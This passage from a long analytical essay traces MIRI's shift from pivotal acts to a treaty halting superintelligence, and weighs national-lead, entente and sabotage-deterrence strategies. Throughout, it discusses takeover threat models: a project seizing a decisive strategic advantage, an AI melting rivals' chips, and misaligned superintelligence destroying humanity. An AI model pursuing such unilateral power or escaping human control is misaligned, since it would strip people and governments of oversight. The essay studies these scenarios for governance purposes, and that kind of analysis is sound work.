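3. Develop some other technology, such as computer emulations of human brains, and use that.

The first seemed impossible to him, but he found the other two promising and thought more modest political measures might buy a little time for them. He also guessed that an exceptionally good organisation was more likely to save the world than a government, because so few governments in history have been exceptionally competent.

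One commenter thought that acting alone was about as impossible as fully aligning an AGI, and that global governance was more promising even if it looked insurmountable. The commenter also worried that during a pivotal act, a rival team that saw its hardware being destroyed might switch on its unfinished AGI before it lost the chance.

### The change of 2024

Little more than a year later, MIRI chose the option Bensinger had called impossible. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

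According to Bourgon, MIRI made the change because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would act. Until recently, he wrote, the obstacles to an international agreement had seemed so obvious that MIRI had put much more hope in solutions that relied on aligned AI.

The new hope came from the public reaction to ChatGPT and later models. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *Time*, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The US Senate majority leader opened a forum there by asking those present how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

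All of this was much stronger evidence that people would discuss the danger than that they would make sacrifices to avoid it. Bourgon considered policy work very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to. One person at MIRI publicly dissented, arguing that the organisation was best at research. The dissenter expected to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

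If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI's next choice was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. This is close to the emergency shutdown that Critch had supported and Yudkowsky had thought impossible in practice.

MIRI still wanted to end the acute risk period. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) had acknowledged that enough technical mastery might in principle make up for unsolved political problems. MIRI now hoped that politics could make up for the lack of technical mastery, at least for a while.

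MIRI doesn't want the halt to last forever. Bourgon said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could properly steer it. According to the 2024 announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by emulating brains on computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter people.

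MIRI now wants to use the first way on Bensinger's list, a halt, to gain time for the third, enhancement. The halt has to last until the enhancement works. One reader of the announcement thought that brain emulation was many decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away. If that is right, the agreement would have to survive many changes of government in every important country.

### No exception for a careful project

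Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?* answers no. It argues that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win the race, because an AI doesn't take on the preferences of whoever builds it and nobody can make a superintelligence do what its operators intend. It compares AI engineers to the operators at Chernobyl, whose reactor exploded even though scientists understood it and the operators had safety manuals, which they neglected. AI engineers don't have such manuals to follow.

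If nobody can align the AI, there is no reason to help a careful project win. That reason was strong when Scott Alexander wrote about Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral. But if a project did solve alignment, it would matter very much who finished first.

The supplement also contains a draft treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* forbids the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", and defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had argued that any AI able to perform a pivotal act could also kill everyone. If so, the treaty would ban every AI that could perform one, whether or not its makers had solved alignment.

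MIRI's technical governance team published a fuller proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement gives the same limits on training as the book's draft, measured in the total number of arithmetic operations:

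| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Monitored |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any run above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The book's draft would require anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to keep them in a facility open to international inspectors. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even at full speed, a group small enough to escape inspection would need a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the last.

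This calculation assumes that algorithms don't improve. If they improved 44-fold in seven years, the rate Ngo had quoted to Yudkowsky, the same 16 chips could then match a two-year run in about 17 days. Both proposals therefore ban research that makes AI more capable, and the book's draft also lets the new international agency tighten its limits. The ban answers Yudkowsky's old argument that restraint only delays disaster, but it demands a lot of governments, which would have to police what people study and publish as well as what they build. The agency might interview former AI researchers and keep track of where they live and work.

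### Who would stop the others?

Under the book's draft treaty, states would do the enforcing that MIRI had once wanted an AI to do. A council of 15 countries would run the agency, and a majority of its members could order an inspection, which the country concerned would have to allow within 24 hours. If somebody still tried to build a superintelligence, any member state could, as a last resort, use force to stop them, even in a country that had never signed. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions.

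Yudkowsky had told Critch that worldwide monitoring would need coercion, and the draft treaty openly includes it. The draft also still allows one actor to act alone, as in a pivotal act, because one government could attack based on its own reading of the evidence, without a council vote. Other members could challenge the decision through a dispute procedure, but probably only after the attack.

The drafters had reason to go this far, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, humanity wouldn't survive a single exception to the treaty. They modelled parts of the text on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. Humanity has survived four exceptions to that treaty: India, Pakistan and Israel, which built nuclear weapons without ever joining it, and North Korea, which did so after leaving.

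They expect that force would rarely be necessary. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another part of the supplement, they imagine the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and several other powers all believing that their survival depends on the ban. A leader who disagreed probably wouldn't want to test such a coalition. This is a reasonable answer if the government that thinks the risk is close to zero is weaker than the coalition, but it doesn't help if the United States or China disagrees.

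### MIRI's view of takeoff

Neither of the reasons Bourgon gave for the new strategy was about the speed of takeoff. He reported that most MIRI researchers thought AGI was fairly near, with a median estimate of nine years in a late 2023 poll. But a forecast of when AGI will arrive is compatible with either a sudden or a gradual takeoff.

Soares had been clearer about takeoff in early 2023, in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, his notes on a draft by Sam Altman. Altman wrote that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems first would give people time to adapt. Soares replied that he expected sharp changes, and that releasing weaker systems wouldn't do much to smooth them out. He also guessed that early AGIs could gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world, and compared giving everyone equal access to them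 to putting a nuclear bomb in every household.

In the same notes, Soares gave a limited defence of acting alone. He thought it acceptable to build defensive technology in secret to buy time, ideally as a government project. If governments did nothing while somebody built a superweapon, he would accept others building the defensive technology, as long as they didn't put people at great risk themselves. He added that people who believe they meet this condition are often wrong.

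In 2025, MIRI still expected AI to become superintelligent quickly. *The Problem* gives a physical reason why AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. The width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow, but a company can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. The book's draft treaty reflects a similar urgency. Its drafters advise against merely preparing to stop later, because they aren't confident that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late.

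MIRI gave up its plan because it no longer believed that anyone would learn to align the AI in time. It did not accept either of the arguments from gradual takeoff. Soares still thought that one project might be able to overpower the rest, and MIRI still thought that somebody had to stop all the projects.

Even so, MIRI's present plan would benefit more from a gradual takeoff than its old one did. To agree to a treaty, governments would have to be frightened before the dangerous system exists, whereas a secret project with an aligned AGI could proceed without the public understanding anything. ChatGPT, a much weaker AI, changed people's minds years before any superintelligence, and a gradual takeoff should keep producing such warnings. MIRI is nevertheless asking governments to act as if there may not be many more of them.

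## Could a government with a lead do what a laboratory could not?

MIRI's treaty would have governments halt advanced AI development together. Other strategists want one government, or an alliance, to build the most advanced AI first and then use its lead to restrain everyone else. This plan is much closer to the original pivotal act, with a state in place of the laboratory. It also avoids part of the capacity argument, because Christiano doubted that a company could get far enough ahead in a gradual takeoff but thought a great power might.

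### Win first, bargain afterwards

The best-known version is in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay released in June 2024 by a former member of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that America should get far enough ahead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If progress runs ten times faster than usual, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, roughly the gap in that war, but a two-month lead equals only 20 months. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive in a very rapid takeoff, but in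 a gradual one the leader would probably need years.

Kannegieter (2024), writing for Lawfare, thought Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the strategy depends less on the date than on whether the lead survives as progress speeds up, which was the weak point in Kokotajlo's argument about companies. Aschenbrenner warned that China could easily steal American companies' methods, or even their trained models, and then race ahead with less caution, so he wanted far stricter security.

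In Aschenbrenner's plan, the leader uses part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the takeoff. A leader that was two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but one that was only two months ahead would end up four months behind, so he expects it not to pause. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they accepted limits on dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

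Aschenbrenner says the world limited nuclear weapons in this way, but the history fits his plan only loosely. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use that lead to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. When countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, five countries had the bomb, and the two superpowers had negotiated much of the text with each other. This is better evidence for a bargain between rivals who can both do great harm than for one dictated by a winner. The promise of non-interference is also hard to believe, because a country that could easily defeat every rival could break it at any time.

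Later in 2024, Dario Amodei proposed a looser version that he called an "entente", which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one) on powerful AI". The coalition would protect its own supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority to put pressure on them, and offer countries a share of AI's benefits for joining. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to give up competing than to fight a stronger coalition.

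Amodei's coalition would recruit countries throughout the race, whereas Aschenbrenner's deal comes near the end. The entente therefore depends less on one moment of overwhelming superiority, which makes it easier to imagine in a gradual takeoff. (By 2026 Amodei was calling for a slower pace, though he still wanted democracies to coordinate first.)

Tegmark calls the entente strategy a suicide race. In an arms race, he writes, the winner is better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. He expects AGI to arrive before any method of controlling it, and thinks China will almost certainly race if the West does.

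One reader thought the underlying disagreement was about which disaster is more likely. According to this reader, Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, but probably puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acts to prevent it. The second range is a guess, but anyone who believed it would accept substantial risk from AI to keep dictators from winning.

Tegmark's alternative also involves coercion, but neither the United States nor China would have to defeat the other first. He wants each to ban AI that nobody can control, purely out of self-interest, and then to coerce the rest of the world into doing the same.

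### MIRI's scenario of a national project

MIRI's technical governance team worked through what a government would have to do in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda built around four scenarios. The one it calls the US National Project draws on both Aschenbrenner and Amodei, and goes roughly as follows:

1. The US government helps American AI companies improve their security and restricts AI exports.
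2. It becomes heavily involved in development, both to keep powerful AI from China, hostile states and terrorists and to advance its own systems.
3. The project builds superintelligence, perhaps by automating AI research.
4. The superintelligence does what its developers intend, which the team says would be a miracle.
5. The government uses it to gain a decisive strategic advantage.
6. It shuts down competing projects and may force other countries into a regime that the United States leads.

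The last step would be a pivotal act. To get there, the project has to meet seven challenges: stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits in hardware or software, avoid building a misaligned AI, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using the project to seize power. If it had an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it would have about a 48% chance of meeting all seven.

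The challenges aren't entirely independent, because a long lead would help with several of them by leaving more time for work such as safety research and turning research into military or economic power. With rivals close behind, the project would be more likely to fail in several ways at once. Preventing abuse is an exception, because a longer lead would give the people in charge more power to abuse.

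The other three scenarios are a halt, in which countries build the means to stop dangerous AI everywhere and later use them; a light-touch world, in which companies carry on with little government intervention; and a threat of sabotage, in which countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to interfere with it. The team rated the risks of all four:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
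|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project rates well only on misuse, because it keeps powerful AI in few hands. These ratings are the team's own judgements, based mainly on its general descriptions of the scenarios. The team concedes that a halt would be hard to achieve and wouldn't be a complete strategy. But the ratings assume that each scenario comes about, so they can't show whether a failed attempt at a halt would be safer than a failed national project.

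A national project could end in a halt if its leaders decided that further development was too dangerous and used their advantage to stop everyone. The team prefers countries to agree on a halt in advance, because a halt imposed by a victorious project would be "very unilateral". It also lists as an open question how the project would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. Wei Dai raised much the same problem about small teams, and a secret government project would also lack outside scrutiny.

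### When is a lead worth seeking?

One comparison of governance strategies weighs seeking a lead against a global moratorium and cooperative development, in which many companies and governments build defences together. Seeking a lead suits a fast takeoff best, because there is little time to cooperate and one country or small coalition is more likely to pull away and stay ahead. A gradual takeoff favours cooperation, because regulations can mature, defences can spread, and a decisive advantage is less likely.

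A lead is most useful when transformative AI is fairly near and alignment is moderately hard, because a single well-run project might then take precautions that competing companies would skip. If alignment is extremely hard, winning is useless because the winner can't control its AI either, and a moratorium looks better. If transformative AI is more than 20 years away, cooperation looks better however hard alignment is.

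How far a state can get ahead also depends on how quickly rivals can copy new methods. If they can catch up easily, no state gets far ahead and ordinary deterrence may keep the peace. Large gaps open up when methods spread slowly compared with the speed of takeoff, and countries then have more reason to race. Seeking a lead too early is especially harmful, because it can start a race without securing the lead and uses up the trust that cooperation or a moratorium would need later.

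All this assumes that each strategy is feasible and that the person choosing has no prior preference among them, so it isn't enough to decide which strategy to adopt. But it does imply that someone who comes to expect a gradual takeoff should find seeking a lead less attractive than before, even if a government would hold that lead.

### What would rivals do in the meantime?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the main argument against a bid for dominance. It argues that if one state tried to monopolise superintelligence, rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, and would do it if the threat failed. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back because it would expect the others to disable any aggressive bid for control.

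Aschenbrenner expects similar behaviour. In a note to his chapter, he writes that there will be a limited window before somebody pulls irreversibly ahead, and that everyone else will have a big incentive to disable the leader's systems during that window. This is a serious problem for his plan, because he wants to offer the deal only when the United States is clearly about to win.

To see why timing matters, suppose a rival values staying roughly equal with the leader at 100 and a war at 0. It thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of keeping the two equal, a 20% chance of starting a war, and a 30% chance of failing without provoking one, in which case it would take the leader's deal. It will then prefer sabotage unless it values the deal at more than about 71. Later, when the leader is better protected, the chance of success might fall to 25% and the chance of failing without a war rise to 55%,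 so a deal worth about 56 would be enough. The leader therefore needs to make its most generous offer early, when the rival is most tempted to act, but under Aschenbrenner's plan it wouldn't yet have offered anything.

A gradual takeoff makes the threat of sabotage more credible, because rivals have time to notice the bid before it succeeds. MIRI's team points out that rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project in less time than the project needs to gain a decisive advantage. A government that needs six months to notice a project, agree on a response and carry it out can stop one that takes three years, but not one that takes three months. The leader's facilities are also hard to hide as long as training the best AI requires many thousands of advanced chips. So even a state that could easily overrule every company in its territory may not be able to act before other states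 do.

The same team criticizes relying on this threat for several reasons. Sabotage could provoke retaliation, so the team rates the risk of war as high. Rivals might no longer be able to see each other's AI development if it came to need fewer chips. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. Aschenbrenner's stricter security would protect the lead but make it harder for rivals to tell how close the leader was, so they might strike too soon or too late.

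The comparison with nuclear weapons has another weakness. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see. To stop a bid for superintelligence, a state would have to strike first, based on an estimate of what somebody else's AI will soon be able to do. A gradual takeoff gives the state more time to make that estimate, but there may never be an obvious moment to act, since each new system is only a little better than the one before.

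In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics of deterrence. They expect capable nations to threaten any AI project that looks like an imminent danger to their survival, and think the right stabilising measures can make a difference to what follows. Their prediction seems plausible, and it counts against a national project even if the critics are right that threats of sabotage are unstable, since instability would make it more dangerous to provoke those threats with a bid for dominance.

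MIRI's team suggests that making the threats reliable might require so much mutual monitoring that the arrangement would resemble an agreed international off switch. Governments could then reach something like a pivotal process through fear of each other, without first agreeing about the dangers of AI.

Other critics think pursuing a lead creates the hostility it is supposed to protect against. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a response to Amodei's later writing, accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. *Against Racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, disputes that racing is even in a powerful country's own interest. It argues that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

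### What if a fast takeoff becomes likely again?

Threats of sabotage would offer little protection against a takeoff that used ordinary computers and finished before anyone noticed. In 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed many people, some thought a new kind of AI might make such a takeoff plausible again. If this new AI needed far less computing power than existing systems, the world would already have a huge surplus of suitable chips, and one project might reach superintelligence suddenly.

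*What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposes a pivotal act for this case. Its author works at the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about the dangers of AI. The author thinks an AI that destroyed the world's chips would also have to suppress humanity forever, because people would rebel against a ban nobody had explained to them.

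The proposed alternative is a "gentle foom", in which an AI would demonstrate how powerful it could become without harming anyone, while trying hard not to break laws or damage property. It would warn people that the next such AI might kill them and that regulation could prevent this. Then it would switch itself off and let humanity decide what to do.

A demonstration has a moral advantage over burning all GPUs, and it resembles those that Critch wanted careful developers to give. But it gives up the lead when the lead is greatest. If the new method works on ordinary chips, another project might be only weeks behind, while governments would need months to pass and enforce a law. The demonstration would also prove that superintelligence was achievable, which could attract more people to the race. It would work much better if governments had already agreed on what to do afterwards.

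One reader thought the purpose of a pivotal act was to buy time while nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. The author replied that somebody would have to know how to align one at least well enough for the act, since otherwise everyone would die immediately. A gentle foom also requires that much alignment, because an AI with the power to take over the world would have to give that power up and switch itself off.

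The slowdown that some people saw in GPT-5 doesn't seem to have lasted. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the leading models' efficiency at research grew faster after December 2025 than before. But those models run in large data centres, which rivals can watch. A new method that needs little computing power is still possible, and a government that relied on deterrence would be badly prepared for it.

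### What a state escapes and what it inherits

Several of the practical objections to a laboratory acting alone don't apply to a government. Nobody in its own country can arrest the team and seize the AI, which is what Yudkowsky's reader expected to happen to a private project. It can fund secret research with taxes, so it doesn't have to reveal what it has by selling products. A great power also starts with a large share of the world's money, industry and military strength.

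A government also has lawful authority, at least at home. It can inspect data centres, license large training runs and order companies to stop, and courts and voters may be able to correct it. If the most dangerous projects were all in one country, its government could stop them without any AI of its own. A government needs an AI lead only to control projects in other countries, where its laws don't apply and the public didn't elect it.

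Christiano's objection that other states would see so much power as a threat to their existence also applies to a government. They might fear a government more than a laboratory, because it already has an army and a history of using it. A nuclear power that tried to dominate the world and failed might also start a nuclear war, whereas a laboratory might lose its computers.

Aligning the AI is no easier for a government than for a laboratory, and a national race could leave less time for it. Stopping other countries would take permanent enforcement, which would give the project's leaders a lasting excuse to keep their power. Soares hoped that the people who ended the acute risk period would be unusually sane and willing to hand over control. Voters and officials choose leaders for many other reasons, and the leader who starts a national project may be out of office before it finishes.

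An alliance would reduce some of these problems. More countries would have consented, and members could refuse to take part if one of them abused the AI. But each new member would slow decisions and add another place secrets could leak from, so a broader alliance would find it harder to keep a lead. If the alliance grew to include its main rival, it would no longer need a lead, and it could use aligned AGI to enforce a moratorium that the leading powers had already accepted. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expresses hope for this outcome.

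## Was it takeoff beliefs or legitimacy that cost pivotal acts their support?

Critics of pivotal acts often gave several reasons at once, some of them unrelated to how fast AI improves, so it is hard to tell which reason changed people's minds. It is also unclear how many people originally supported the idea.

### How much support was there to lose?

The term "pivotal act" caught on late. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* says, from memory, that it spread rapidly once MIRI released its 2021 conversations, three years after Christiano had published his case for gradual takeoff. If this recollection is typical, most people learned the term after a detailed argument against the forecast behind it had been published. MIRI had set out the plan itself by 2017, so some people may have supported it under another name. But the dates don't fit the claim that a widely popular plan lost its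 support once strategists discovered gradual takeoff.

Critch wrote in April 2022 that he didn't think most people in his circles, the effective altruism and LessWrong rationalist communities, favoured pivotal acts. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* he describes why supporters were hard to count. Some people at events told him that an AI lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but when pressed said that of course they didn't mean it. Others did mean it, and told him that shutting down rival labs by force was the only moral thing for a lab to do.

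Every successful AI research group Critch talked to rejected the argument for pivotal acts. But labs have a selfish reason to reject it however fast takeoff is. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch points out that a chief executive who hires people willing to invade other companies' property has to wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and use AGI against the company.

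Most people said nothing about pivotal acts, and their silence is hard to interpret. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* thought that many readers already expected several groups to build AGI and at least one of them to destroy the world, but had never asked how the first group might prevent this. The commenter's explanation was that some people treated alignment as an enjoyable puzzle and so didn't feel responsible for solving the whole problem, while others took it seriously but avoided ideas that sounded strange and frightening.

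Another reader replied that researchers hadn't overlooked the question. Many expected that no project would gain a vast lead and that there would be plenty of early evidence of misalignment, perhaps including smaller disasters. In that case the task is to keep careful projects ahead and catch failures early. A third reader had always considered pivotal acts important but had kept quiet, partly to avoid giving bad people ideas and partly because more capable people were presumably studying them in private. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a defender of pivotal acts likewise wrote that most people who thought one necessary probably weren't willing to say so.

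Support can also shrink as a share of a field without anyone changing their mind. One newcomer to AI safety thought that a larger share of its researchers expected a slow takeoff than before, and suggested three possible reasons for this and other shifts: new people had arrived with different views, the original thinkers had changed their minds, or readers had misunderstood the original thinkers from the start. The newcomer doubted that any one of these explained everything.

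New arrivals could greatly reduce the share of a field that supports pivotal acts, even if no existing supporter changed their mind. Suppose 50 people in a field of 100 support pivotal acts. If another 400 people join and only 40 of them agree, support falls from 50% to 18%, even though the number of supporters rises from 50 to 90.

Interviews don't settle the matter either. In 2024 the research organisation FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety*, which summarises conversations with 17 specialists about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what could prevent one. The interviews don't measure support for pivotal acts, because the standard questions didn't mention them. The interviewer also warns that the sample isn't necessarily representative. Nobody from MIRI took part, although the interviewer had approached people there.

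The interviews do give some idea of what people suggested when the question was open-ended. The interviewer asked respondents to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say how. Eight talked about technical solutions, seven about regulation, and six about spreading concern for safety among AI developers. The suggestion in the summary closest to a pivotal act came from one respondent, who said that the first five or so AGIs, if sufficiently aligned, might stop a sixth from seizing power.

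A belief in gradual takeoff doesn't fully explain these answers. Four respondents thought that progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and only one thought this unlikely. One of the four, David Krueger, found it highly plausible that the world could go from much like today's to one with superhuman AI running amok in less than a month. He also thought humanity was really bad at global coordination. Yet he recommended explaining the risks to policymakers and studying what regulation could achieve. Nobody asked him about pivotal acts, so he may have thought them impossible, wrong or not worth mentioning, but a pivotal act wasn't his first suggestion even though he expected a fast takeoff.

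### Four reasons to give up the plan

Someone might have abandoned pivotal acts for any of four reasons. If a reason really was decisive, it should be visible in who gave up, when they did so, and what would change their mind again:

| Reason | Who gives up | When | What would bring them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity:** no project can get far enough ahead | People who had counted on one project pulling away | When they come to expect close competition | A project with a large lead that it can keep |
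| **Need:** nobody has to stop all the others at once | People who expect weaker AI to provide warnings and defences | When they come to expect useful AI well before dangerous AI | Signs that the warnings and defences are failing |
| **Legitimacy:** one group shouldn't decide for everyone | People who object to private power or to the mistrust it causes | At any time, even while they expect a fast takeoff | Consent and outside checks |
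| **Despair:** nobody can align an AI that is strong enough | People who had counted on alignment research | When that research fails | A breakthrough in alignment |

People who give up on pivotal acts only because they think an AI project would lack the capacity to carry one out should become more pessimistic. They still think somebody has to stop the other projects, so they should look for a stronger actor, such as a great power or a coalition.

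People who dropped pivotal acts because they no longer thought one was needed can be expected to be more optimistic and not to look for a replacement. One researcher who often argued with Yudkowsky about this wanted aligned AI to do ordinary jobs, from running factories to enforcing agreements between laboratories. The researcher argued that if aligned AI did these jobs about as well as unaligned AI could, humans could hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. New weapons might eventually require a strong world government, but that could wait, because a society full of capable AI might do a century's worth of thinking in a few years, and a problem still unsolved in 2045 might be solved by 2047.

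If concerns about legitimacy cost pivotal acts support, some critics should have raised them long before gradual takeoff became a common forecast. Hanson did so in 2008, when he complained that many people would see MIRI's original project as an act of war. But he also expected a gradual takeoff, so even this early example doesn't separate the effect of legitimacy concerns from that of takeoff beliefs.

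The FAR AI interviews show that similar worries persisted in 2023 and 2024, though they were about the whole field. Richard Ngo thought people in AI safety were too keen to gain money, influence and control over the values of AI, and that this had made many outsiders distrust them. Holly Elmore, who wanted to take the issue to the public, criticised the hope of influencing the first AGI through back-room deals.

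People who have lost hope in alignment won't go back to supporting pivotal acts just because a project has a long lead or the United Nations has approved its plan, since neither helps if the AI kills everyone.

### Who changed their mind, and why?

In 2021 an EA Forum user asked what people should do about AI if takeoff was going to be slow. For years the user had expected a fast takeoff with one dominant actor, and had concluded that people should both make the leading labs care about safety and solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one chance. The user was now at least half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and involve many actors, and had much less idea what to do.

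Here a new belief about takeoff clearly undermined someone's plan, and the questioner doesn't raise anybody's right to act. But the questioner doesn't mention a pivotal act either, so the question is evidence only about the wider strategy to which pivotal acts belonged. The need argument would also predict that the questioner became more optimistic, which didn't happen. The questioner thought a second or third attempt might make alignment easier, but that competition would give companies growing reasons to ignore safety and powerful private interests might capture governments.

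One answer explained the difference in terms of an alignment tax, the extra time and money it takes to build a safe AI instead of an unsafe one. A project far ahead of its rivals can take on a large tax and still finish first. If many companies are competing, all of them have to be willing to take it on. They might accept a tax of 1%, about a week on a two-year project, but probably not 100 times the computing power and three more years of testing. A small lead therefore makes safety methods with a large tax much less useful, regardless of who is in charge or what right they have to act.

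Critch's objections to one company planning to overrule everyone else are the obvious evidence for the legitimacy explanation, because they apply at any speed of takeoff. However, nothing he wrote in these posts suggests that he had ever supported pivotal acts, so his objections are better evidence of why some people never supported them than of why supporters changed their minds. Part of his argument also depends on how fast takeoff is expected to be, because in a sufficiently abrupt takeoff a company would have no surprising capabilities to show outsiders until it was too late.

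Christiano gives both kinds of reason against pivotal acts in consecutive items of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argues that many smaller contributions can reduce the risk, and that a laboratory powerful enough to act alone would threaten every state. He holds these views even though he thinks that the world will probably become unrecognisable within years, and possibly within months, once AI has a large impact, and that an AI takeover could look like a sudden coup.

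Christiano doesn't have much faith in governments either. In 2019 he was about evenly split on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, and Covid made him more pessimistic. But he thinks the chance that governments will restrict dangerous AI by ordinary political means is much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving at all. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, and how "toxic" such a plan is. If Christiano became certain of a fast takeoff, he would expect little time for many small contributions, but his argument about governments would still apply.

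One alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's list in 2023 considers a fairly fast takeoff plausible and leans towards Yudkowsky's side of the debate, but still dislikes talk of pivotal acts.

The reviewer takes a fast takeoff seriously for two main reasons. Current AI seems to lack several important properties of human thinking, and each may take a breakthrough to supply, so progress could come in spurts. AI designed specifically to improve itself could also progress much faster than AI that only helps human researchers.

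The second reason builds on a growth curve that Christiano had used. Let capability x grow at the rate ax², where a is larger for AI that is better at improving itself. In this model, capability becomes infinite after a time of 1/(ax). Now suppose that a new kind of AI starts out worse than the old kind but catches up at some level x, and that its a is ten times as large. Capability doesn't jump when it catches up, because both kinds are at the same level. But if the old kind would have taken ten more years to reach infinite capability, the new kind will take one. A person can therefore accept Christiano's picture of smooth progress and still expect progress to speed up very suddenly.

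The reviewer objects that the term "pivotal act" carries too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments, and prefers "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which allows for more kinds of protection. The reviewer also thinks Yudkowsky's example of melting GPUs assumes an AI that accepts human correction, whereas the reviewer has more hope of teaching an AI what humans value. But the defense system would still need an aligned AI powerful enough to run it. Political objections seem to have led the reviewer to drop the term while keeping much of the plan.

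MIRI is the most important case because it was the main advocate of pivotal acts. It changed course because it lost hope of aligning AI in time, without accepting that takeoff would be gradual or that acting alone was always wrong. In a comment on the 2023 review, Yudkowsky wrote that neither tinkering with weak, harmless systems nor clever theories would solve the problem.

Despair explains MIRI's change of course better than it explains the timing. MIRI kept recommending pivotal acts for about two years after its main research programme had failed, and turned to treaties only when governments seemed more willing to act. People can stick with a plan they expect to fail until they find one that seems slightly less hopeless, so the arrival of a better alternative should be counted as a fifth reason, alongside the four in the table.

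Of these five people, none who supported pivotal acts and kept expecting a fast takeoff gave up on them purely because nobody had the right to perform one. Legitimacy may still have been important, since five cases are very few and it may have stopped many people from becoming supporters. But there is less evidence that it drove existing supporters away than that takeoff beliefs or despair did. The expectation of a gradual takeoff probably did more to keep newer researchers from adopting the plan, and despair did more to make its original advocates drop it.

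### Why the reasons are hard to separate

People usually object more strongly to an illegitimate act when there was a legitimate alternative. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin, for example, but not if the owner can tell them by phone where the key is. A gradual takeoff gives people more time to find legitimate alternatives to a pivotal act, so expecting one can strengthen the objection that the act is illegitimate.

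Suppose someone will accept a pivotal act without permission only if it raises humanity's chance of survival by at least 20 percentage points compared with working through governments:

| | Chance of survival with a pivotal act | Chance through governments | Difference | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 40% | 5% | 35 points | Yes |
| Gradual takeoff | 40% | 30% | 10 points | No |

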